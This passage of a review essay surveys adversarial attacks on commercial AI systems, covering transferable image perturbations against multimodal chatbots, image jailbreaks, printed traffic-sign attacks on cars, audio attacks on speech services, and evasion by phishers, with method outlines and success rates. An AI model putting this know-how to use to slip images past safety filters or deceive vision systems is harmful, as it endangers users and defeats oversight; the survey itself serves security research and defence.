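Crops and changes of resolution serve a similar purpose. An alteration that works only at one exact size and position probably exploits a quirk of the open encoders, and the hidden model may resize or cut up the image differently. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a target image reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then moves to 112 and finally 224, so it copies the rough layout first and the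 details later. Its average success on five models was 81.4%. This fell to 77.6% without the progression, and to 62.8% when the attack matched only the encoders' final features, not those from earlier layers.

Encoders also return features for each small patch of an image. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, sort each image's patches into ten groups and match the groups by minimising

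Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between group i in the altered image and group j in the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that match. A strict version gives every group the same total weight, so even a patch of sky must find a partner in a picture without sky. Jia and colleagues relax this rule for groups that have no good match. They also vary the brightness and colour balance at each step.

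On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, the complete attack had an average success rate of 85.5%. The rate fell to 69.2% without patch matching and to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour. Replacing the relaxed matching rule with strict matching had a smaller effect, reducing the rate to 81.2%.

Building such an image takes little computing time. Wang and colleagues needed 109 seconds per image on an A100, which would cost about 9 cents even at Runpod's price for the newer H100. Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 pairs in three hours on four H200s, or 43 seconds of one GPU's time per image. More computation does not always help. Jia and colleagues raised success from 69.5% to 85.5% by increasing the number of steps from 100 to 300, but 500 steps gave 84.5%. The steps beyond 300 may only fit the image more closely to the open encoders.

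### From cloud services to chatbots

Before chatbots accepted images, researchers tried transfer attacks on commercial image-recognition services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large study of these attacks on the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Several rules of thumb from laboratory work did not hold on these platforms. Simpler surrogates did not reliably produce better attacks, and no surrogate architecture was always best. A developer could therefore learn little about these services by testing transfer between two research models.

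In 2023, attacks on text seemed to transfer much more easily. Zou and colleagues built GCG suffixes on Vicuna and related open models and tested them on commercial chatbots. They tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 87% of requests, GPT-4 to about half, Google's PaLM 2 to 66%, and Claude 2 to only 2%. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models.

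Later studies did not find such broad transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues' 15% on Qwen3-8B is consistent with that finding.

Early image attacks on chatbots had modest success. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, made Bard misdescribe 22% of images, counting any wrong description as a success. Yuan and colleagues later used the same method with a chosen target on six newer commercial models and failed on all 100 pairs.

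M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, changed this by matching random crops of the source to the target. The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack in 2026, it succeeded on 68.1% of image pairs on GPT-4o and 23.0% on the newer GPT-5.4. Different pairs, an updated GPT-4o or a different threshold for success could each partly explain the lower rate on GPT-4o.

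The figure for GPT-5.4 looks reliable, because Jia and colleagues measured 21.9% and Yuan and colleagues 23.4%. Their results for other attacks agree less. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 27.7% of pairs in Jia and colleagues' tests but on 1% in Yuan and colleagues' tests, which used only 100 pairs for this attack. One team's test of a rival method is therefore weak evidence of how well that method works.

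### The 2026 results

All three teams used 1,000 image pairs for their main results. Each pair combined a source image from a 2017 contest on adversarial examples with a target image from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The hidden model described the altered image and, separately, the target image. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of each team's new attack on some of the models it tested.

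| Model attacked | Study | ε | Similarity needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 55.7% |
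| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude 4.7 | Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 76.5% |
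| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.9 | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.5 | 92.5% |

The first five rows average 66.7%. They are the cleanest test because Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings by trying it on six other, older commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, where the average was 75.0%. The attack needs no queries to build an image, but its settings depended on answers from the companies' models.

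The drop from 75.0% to 66.7% is only weak evidence that newer models resist the attack better. Three of the five newer models belong to the GPT family, which was also the hardest to attack among the older models. The success rate fell by about seven points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but rose by almost four from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash.

An old attack can be much less effective on a new model, as M-Attack was on GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-4o. Within about a year, though, attackers had methods that succeeded on more than 60% of pairs on GPT-5.4. The choice of open encoders probably contributed. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, two groups which share a member, both added two other encoders to the three versions of CLIP, while Yuan and colleagues used only CLIP.

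Letting the model reason before it answered made almost no difference. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 44.5% without extended reasoning and 46.1% with it. On Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 76.8% without it and 74.0% with it. The attack changes the features before the language model receives them, so the model can reason only about the altered features.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports even higher success rates against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method covers parts of an image to see how a model's description changes, then concentrates the alteration where it should have the most effect. The attack succeeded on up to 93% of attempts when the descriptions came from an open model, and up to 97% when they came from the model under attack. Both figures are best cases, so they are not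 comparable with the averages above.

### Same attack, different thresholds

Yuan and colleagues scored the same attack at four thresholds. The last row averages all nine commercial versions they tested, three of which used extended reasoning.

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
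| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |
| Average of all nine | 84.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% | 7.0% |

The fall is steep because the judge's instructions require a much closer match for higher scores. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that the two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or miss details. A score of 0.8 to 0.9 means that they share a subject and are closely related, and 1.0 means that they have nearly the same meaning throughout. If the target shows two children flying a red kite on a beach, a description of a person with a kite in a field might pass at a threshold of 0.5 but would fail at 0.9.

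The 66.7% average and the rates of 3% to 15% can both be correct, because the average measures how often the model reports roughly the right subject, while the lower rates measure how often it gives almost the same description as for the real target. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, about seven in eight of the attacks that succeed at a similarity threshold of 0.5 fail at 0.9. Jia and colleagues' rates would probably fall similarly, because their average similarity on Claude Opus 5 was 0.59, slightly below the 0.61 that Yuan and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.6, where only 12.1% of attacks passed the 0.9 threshold.

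A keyword count supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues took up to three nouns from each description of a target image and looked for them in the description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared in 73% of cases, but all appeared in only 20%. On Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92% and 28%. Common nouns can match by chance, so the first figure in each pair probably overstates the attack's success.

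Accidental matches seem to matter little on the commercial models at the 0.5 threshold, where four older attacks that Yuan and colleagues ran on the same kind of image pairs scored 0% or 1%. But on Google's open model Gemma 3, those four attacks scored between 9% and 16% at 0.5. At 0.9, one of them still scored 10% and the newest attack scored 9.5%, so the newest attack's successes at that threshold are no evidence that it worked on Gemma. The older attacks may score higher on Gemma because it describes many of these pictures in similar terms.

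The strict threshold may also reject some real successes, because a model can give two different descriptions of the same unaltered photograph. Measuring this would require scoring pairs of descriptions of the same target image and counting how many exceed 0.9.

The right threshold depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to make a filter mistake a weapon for a kite, the attack only has to change the subject the filter sees, so 0.5 is a reasonable test. An attacker who wants an assistant to report particular people, numbers or actions also needs the details to match, and the results at 0.9 suggest that this seldom works.

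### The budget and the image pairs

The perturbation budget changes the rates about as much as the threshold does. Yuan and colleagues varied it on 100 image pairs and three commercial models:

| ε | Average success at the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The usual budget in these tests, 16/255, is twice the 8/255 common in tests of adversarially trained classifiers. At 8/255, the attack succeeded less than half as often. Whether people would notice a change of 16/255 depends on the picture. Jia and colleagues measured image quality on three examples, and their figures correspond to a typical change of about 7 out of 255 per pixel value, but three examples are too few to tell us much about a set of 1,000 images.

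The choice of pairs also affects the results. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0% on the 1,000 pairs but 85.5% on a set of 100, against the same six models. The 100 pairs were probably just easier, since two rival attacks also did about ten points better on them (63.8% instead of 53.7%, and 69.0% instead of 58.9%). Jia and colleagues had tuned their settings on 100 pairs, but overfitting to that set would not explain the rivals' higher scores. If two attacks were each tested on a different set of 100 pairs, a five-point difference between them is weak evidence that one is better.

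Jia and colleagues checked whether the attack works mainly on image pairs that already look alike. The average CLIP similarity between source and target was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones, a difference too small to explain why some pairs are easier to attack.

Results on random pairs may still not predict how often a real attack would succeed. An attacker usually has one aim, such as getting a particular picture past a filter, and can try many target photographs of the same harmless subject. Each pair in these tests had only one target, so an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could be higher than the published rate. If the source picture itself is difficult, though, other targets may fail too.

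### Misdescribing an image and breaking a rule

In all these tests, the hidden model gives a wrong answer to a harmless question about a harmless photograph, but it breaks no rule. The mistake can still do damage if another program relies on the description. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* that altered images can make commercial models mistake hazardous content for safe content.

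In an image jailbreak, the attacker adds an image to a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such images on more than 40 open models. They optimised each image against one model or a group of models, then tried it on others. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the originals.

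Attacks partly transferred in only two cases: between models that had started from identical components and differed slightly in their later training data, and between successive versions of a single model during training. Building the attack on a larger group of models very similar to the target also improved the results. Outsiders rarely have access to models this similar to a closed commercial one.

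The difference probably arises because only one of the attacks can copy an ordinary picture. To make a model identify an image as a kite, the attacker copies features that any good encoder should produce for a picture of a kite. No ordinary picture means "answer this forbidden request", so the optimisation has to find a pattern that happens to push one particular language model towards an opening phrase chosen in advance.

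Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks can transfer if they act on the input, which all models share, but generally do not if they act on internal representations, which differ between models. Image jailbreaks would act on internal representations, because the language model receives the image only as internal features from the encoder.

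The 2026 success rates are therefore not evidence that an image can disable a commercial model's safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues' failed attacks also don't show that the models are safe from other kinds of jailbreak.

### Between the altered image and the product

The main results are for altered images that reach the model intact. A social network, messaging app or screenshot can compress or resize an image before it reaches a real product. Jia and colleagues applied six kinds of processing to their images before sending them to the six older commercial models, using 100 pairs for each test.

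| Processing | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that keeps edges (total-variation minimisation) | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compressor | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned cleaning program | 58.7% |

Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate by only about five points, and even the most effective treatment left more than half the pairs vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues also found that JPEG compression had little effect, and that cropping the edges of the image did not reduce success. But a light blur reduced average success on three commercial models from 60% to 18%, and to 3% on GPT-5.4.

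The blur result does not show how much protection blur gives, because the attack was not designed to withstand it. An attacker who expected blur could add blurred copies to the variations used while building the image, so blur needs to be tested against that kind of adaptive attack. Blurring every picture might also make a product worse at reading small print.

These tests also used small images and simple questions. Jia et al. and Yuan et al. reduced their source images to 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than a phone photograph. Yuan et al. say their method is not designed for screenshots full of text, and they leave open whether it works when the user asks specific questions or continues the conversation. An AI agent that operates a web browser mostly deals with screenshots and specific tasks, so a success rate measured on image descriptions cannot be applied to it directly.

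Filters and account bans played almost no part either. Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues sent their images through the companies' programming interfaces and asked for descriptions of everyday scenes, which are unlikely to trigger a safety filter. If the source or the target showed forbidden content, a separate filter might detect it before the main model answered. An attacker would then need an image that fools both the filter and the model, and success against one doesn't guarantee success against the other.

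Bans should hinder a transfer attack less than one that relies on queries, because a transfer attack sends only the finished image, while HopSkipJump can need thousands of queries to make one. The attacker can also test the image on the same commercial model through a separate account and use it against the victim only if it works there. This takes a few more queries, but it could raise a success rate of 60% much closer to 100% if the victim's product uses the same version of the model and processes images in the same way.

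## Do physical and spoken attacks work on commercial products?

Some printed attacks reliably fool traffic-sign recognition in particular commercial cars. Attempts to hide a real sign have mostly failed, but a 2025 attempt to fake one worked on nearly every drive past it. Spoken attacks have also fooled commercial speech services, with success rates ranging from about half to nearly 100%, depending mainly on what the attacker wants the system to recognize.

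### What a printed attack must survive

An attacker who prints an altered sign doesn't control the pixels that the model receives, because the printer changes the colours and the camera films the sign from varying distances and angles in varying light. Distance alone can determine whether an attack works. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes a road poster that makes a vision system detect an object that isn't there. The poster worked best from 9 to 10 metres away. From closer up, the camera may miss part of the poster, and from farther away, the poster fills too little of the image.

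The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attackers have used since 2018. They optimise the sign for its average effect over many simulated photographs instead of for a single one. In Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the calculation for hiding a sign amounts to

minimise over δ: average over t and b of [ c · L(t(x + δ), b) ] + ‖δ‖²

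Here x is the picture of the sign, δ the change to it, t a random set of distortions and b a random street scene. L is small when the detector, the model that finds signs in the scene, makes the mistake the attacker wants. The last term keeps the change small, and c sets the balance. A higher c makes the attack more robust but easier to see. Each step works as follows:

1. Rotate and tilt the sign, change its brightness and colours, and add noise.
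2. Blur it to imitate a shaking camera, and lower its resolution to imitate distance.
3. Paste it into a street scene at a random size.
4. Run the detector on 16 such pictures, and use the gradient of the average loss to adjust the sign.

Jia and colleagues filmed their printed signs from up to 30 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees, in sun, under cloud and at night. They also drove past the signs at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. The attack hid a speed limit sign from their own detector in 96.5% of video frames and faked one in 60.5%. The success rate for hiding the sign fell to 50% under cloud at 25 to 30 metres, and reflections weakened the attack at night.

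Computing such a sign costs little. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes 63 minutes on an A100 with Jia and colleagues' method and 27 minutes with its own. That is about $3.00 and $1.30, even at Runpod's price for the newer H100. Jia and colleagues had their signs made to the official specifications for material and size, and Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square, but neither paper gives the cost of materials. Testing probably costs more than printing, since somebody has to drive past each sign repeatedly.

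### Four cars and thirty set-ups

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

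Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limit signs, and Car 2 both, which gave five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign and had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019 and Jia and colleagues' FTE from 2022. None of the developers had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the developers' advice. They built each attack on two surrogates, the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 set-ups across the five functions.

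They then drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
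| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful set-ups hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, and every other set-up failed in all three. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates measure different things, because Wang and colleagues counted drives past a sign, while the original papers' rate is based on video frames from tests on research models.

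The 6.67% also understates the danger to owners of Car 2. An attacker who had tested the signs on that model would use one of the two that worked. The other three cars had only three runs per set-up, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But those cars recognised the sign in all 54 runs, so it is unlikely that many of these attacks work often on them.

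Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure seems too high, because they count every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and assume that one car model represents its whole brand.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Most of these cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory every time, but Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes.

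Suppose a car approaches a sign in two stages, far and near, each long enough for the car to store any sign it detects. An attack that fails in every far frame and works in every near frame has a per-frame success rate of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a real stop sign, it fails overall, because the car detects the sign in the far stage and keeps it in memory. If it is meant to fake a stop sign, it succeeds, because the car detects the fake in the near stage.

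With m stages and a success rate of f₁ to f_m in each, the chances for the whole approach are

hiding = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

faking = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five stages, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. This gap of 93.8 percentage points is the largest that Wang and colleagues calculate for two to five stages. The formulas can also reverse which attack is more likely to succeed. Jia and colleagues report per-frame success rates of 96.5% for hiding and 60.5% for faking, but over five stages those rates would give 84% for hiding and 99% for faking.

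Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks, tested them on research models at distances of 0 to 30 metres, and used the formula to estimate the effect of memory.

| Attack | Own model, per frame | Own model, with memory | Six other models, per frame | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

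A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly along a single stretch of road. On its own model, RP2 hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. That is why its estimate with memory is lower on its own model than on the others.

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that fake a sign. SIB's method for faking a stop sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6% on its own model and 64.2% on the others, although it fooled fewer frames than SIB's hiding method did. With memory, improving a faking method also adds little to its success. A refinement that clearly raised RP2's success per frame increased the estimate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

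These estimates depend on how quickly a car memorises a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiment shows only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second. For a car covering the 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, RP2's figures give about 15% if memorising takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formula also treats the stages as independent, but they share the same sign, light and camera. An attack that works in one stage is therefore probably more likely to work in the next, which would make hiding easier than the formula suggests.

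Memory of signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory. Car 2 did have it, and was the only car that any attack fooled. The cars' models may differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say more study is needed to explain why Car 2 was so vulnerable.

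### One car in 2022 and two in 2025

*Rogue Signs* (2018) reported success rates above 95% for altered signs and advertisements in drive-by tests that imitated how a car would film them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Jia and colleagues later drove an unnamed 2021 car past two altered versions of a 40 km/h sign, one meant to hide the sign from the car and one meant to make the car misread it. The car did not display the 40 km/h limit in either case.

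Jia and colleagues confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once. The rebuilt version scored 98.7% on the research model, against 98.8% for the original, but it failed in all 30 runs on the four newer cars. The cars and signs were different, so these failures don't refute the earlier result, but they show that one success on one car is poor evidence that an attack will work on others.

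Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four-car study, had much more success in 2025 with fake signs. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The attacker adjusts the noise, rather than the pixels, until a surrogate detector classifies the picture as the chosen sign. A second loss keeps the picture close to a description that omits the sign's usual features, such as the word "STOP". The result looks more like graffiti or a logo than a traffic sign.

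They tested the posters on two commercial cars, using a 5 km/h limit and, on one car, a warning of children crossing. Each car drove past ten times per scenario, with the poster straight ahead or to the side. The fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs, which would be about one failure in 30 or 40 runs. Between runs they drove the car away to clear its memory, so a sign remembered from an earlier run cannot explain the result.

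The gap between 6.67% and 97% has several possible causes. The newer study faked signs instead of hiding them, used a different method and tested different cars. Faking alone could account for much of the gap, since SIB's estimated success on unfamiliar models was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking. But DiffSign also transfers much better, fooling eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average in digital tests. SIB averaged 17.0% and did well only on the model used to build it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign are still a small sample.

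People do notice something odd about the posters. Of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life. NutNet, an automatic defence that looks for suspicious patches, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with NutNet running, the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. Another defence, NAPGuard, left 97% of genuine signs detectable but let 83% of attacks through.

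### From the display to the brakes

All three studies counted an attack on a commercial car as successful if the display showed the wrong thing, which an attentive driver could ignore. The risk is greater if the car reacts to signs by itself. Wang and colleagues say some systems try to do this, but none of the three studies measured whether a commercial car braked.

Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator. DiffSign's fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. SIB's made it stop in none, because the car recognised the sign only at short range, too late to react. To change how the car drives, a fake sign therefore has to be recognised at more than one moment, and the formula for faking ignores this.

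Whether an attack on a self-driving system works depends on the driving function as well as the attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* contrasts altered stop signs, none of which the simulated car ran, with an attack by Sato and colleagues on automated lane centring. In that attack, patches on the road surface made the car leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring steers continuously, so a driver has little time to correct a mistake.

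### Why gradients alone did not fool voice assistants

A speech recogniser turns sound into features, uses a model to turn the features into likely pieces of text, and assembles those pieces into words. An attacker who has the whole system can compute a gradient back to the recording and change it slightly so that the system transcribes it as a chosen sentence. Early attacks did this with open systems, but according to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and a later version worked only with particular devices and rooms.

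Commercial services also hide their weights. Attackers can estimate a gradient from queries only if the service returns scores, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) notes that providers can easily withhold these because ordinary users don't need them. It adds that speech signals and the complex design of speech systems make it hard to reuse black-box attacks developed for images. One early black-box attack succeeded only 35% of the time even after many queries, and it did not apply to commercial systems.

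The loudspeaker problem has a solution much like the one for printed signs. A microphone records a sound together with its echoes:

recording(n) = Σₖ h(k) · x(n − k) + noise

Here x is the sound the attacker plays, n is the time step, and h is the room impulse response, which is the pattern of echoes that follows a very short click. The attacker simulates these echoes while optimising the sound, as the designer of an adversarial sign simulates viewing distances and angles.

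Devil's Whisper, the best-known early success on commercial devices, hid commands in music played through loudspeakers. *aaeCAPTCHA* reports that 98% of the target commands worked. That figure counts commands, so it doesn't show how many times an attacker would have to play each one. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists Devil's Whisper among the attacks that do not transfer, so an attacker has to build it for a particular system.

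### Speech attacks that transfer

Recent work tries to build audio attacks that transfer to other systems. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) brings the internal features of the altered recording closer to those of another recording, much as attacks on vision-language models do with images. It reports better transfer to two commercial speech services. The attacks in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), which use recordings with two sound sources, transferred to Microsoft's Azure service 48.24% of the time on average. The paper calls this rate relatively promising because most audio attacks fail to transfer.

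Jin and colleagues report higher rates for AudioShield, a program that alters a caller's voice so that an eavesdropper's software can't transcribe it. It prepares one alteration in advance that can be applied to any speech, because a live conversation leaves no time to optimise one for each sentence. The program makes this alteration to a compressed representation of the voice and then rebuilds the sound from it, which keeps the speech clearer than adding noise would.

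AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time on commercial services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, and its success averaged 69% when the sound travelled through the air. It only needs to make the transcript wrong, and a single wrong word is enough for that, although one wrong word may not protect a conversation very well. These figures are therefore little help in estimating the risk that a stranger could command someone's voice assistant, which would require every word of the chosen command to be transcribed correctly.

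Language models that accept speech directly are a newer target. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that attacks played through the air on the open model Qwen-Audio succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the assumed attacker, when the optimisation included simulated echoes. Success rates were much lower without the simulation, and making the alteration louder did not make up for its absence. Across eight open models, success rates fell as the distance grew from one metre to three.

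Attacks that use ordinary speech lose less of their effect when played across a room. In the same tests, a jailbreak that used only spoken persuasion, with no added noise, worked about as well through the air as when uploaded directly. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) found a similar pattern on commercial models that are now out of date, GPT-4o and a version of Gemini. When attacks were played from a phone to a laptop 1.5 metres away, the results were largely similar to those for direct uploads, with some loss on the more difficult requests.

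## Do real attackers use adversarial examples?

Criminals alter pictures to get them past machine learning models, and the alterations often work. Most of the evidence comes from phishing pages and illegal advertising, where people make simple edits to images, such as blurring, cropping, covering or adding noise. Researchers have also defeated commercial security products, but none of the documented crimes clearly depended on an optimised attack such as PGD.

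A logo that a phisher blurs to confuse a detector is an adversarial example in the broad sense. It is unclear whether anyone outside research and security testing computes such alterations.

### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data by 2022. The search is weak evidence against that prediction, because it finds only reports that use researchers' terms, and victims may not know or publish how an attack worked.

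The team then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The product uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of real sites and find login forms. It blocks or allows a page when its confidence is high and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Phishers can hardly query it, because they would have to subscribe to the product, open a page of their own and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist.

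In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at imitations of the 40 websites that phishers targeted most, and started with 9,174 pages the detector was uncertain about. Two team members had to inspect screenshots of 4,600 pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector was uncertain about the other inspected pages for different reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background that was missing from its training data.

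| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "log in" | 6 |
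| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name in the picture, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. The screenshots are public, so other researchers can check the classification.

None of this clearly needed a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not prove that no phisher had used one, because a finished image doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. A phisher who blurred a logo on a hunch could produce a page that looks identical to one made by a program that tried 50 strengths of blur on a surrogate and kept the best. Apruzzese and colleagues write that only the attacker could know for certain which method was used, although digital forensics might help.

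An investigator could expose some attacks by comparing the picture with the original. FGSM, for example, changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, which hand editing would not do. But the investigator needs the original, and compression may destroy the pattern.

The choice of pages is a bigger problem. An optimised attack that worked well would lead the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence. The product would then allow the page without sending it to an analyst, so it would not be among the 9,174. The study therefore describes attacks that partly worked, against one product in one month.

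### Altered pictures in illegal advertising

A larger study looked at pornographic pictures that advertise illegal products. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. (This is not the team led by another Yuan that tested chatbots in 2026.) Both platforms ban explicit content, so the advertisers have to get past filters. The team's program, Malèna, finds such pictures in four steps:

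1. Keep images that contain text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details.
2. Find each person in the image and cut out that region.
3. Run a classifier for explicit content on each region.
4. Send the images it flags to four existing detectors, and keep those that at least one detector misses.

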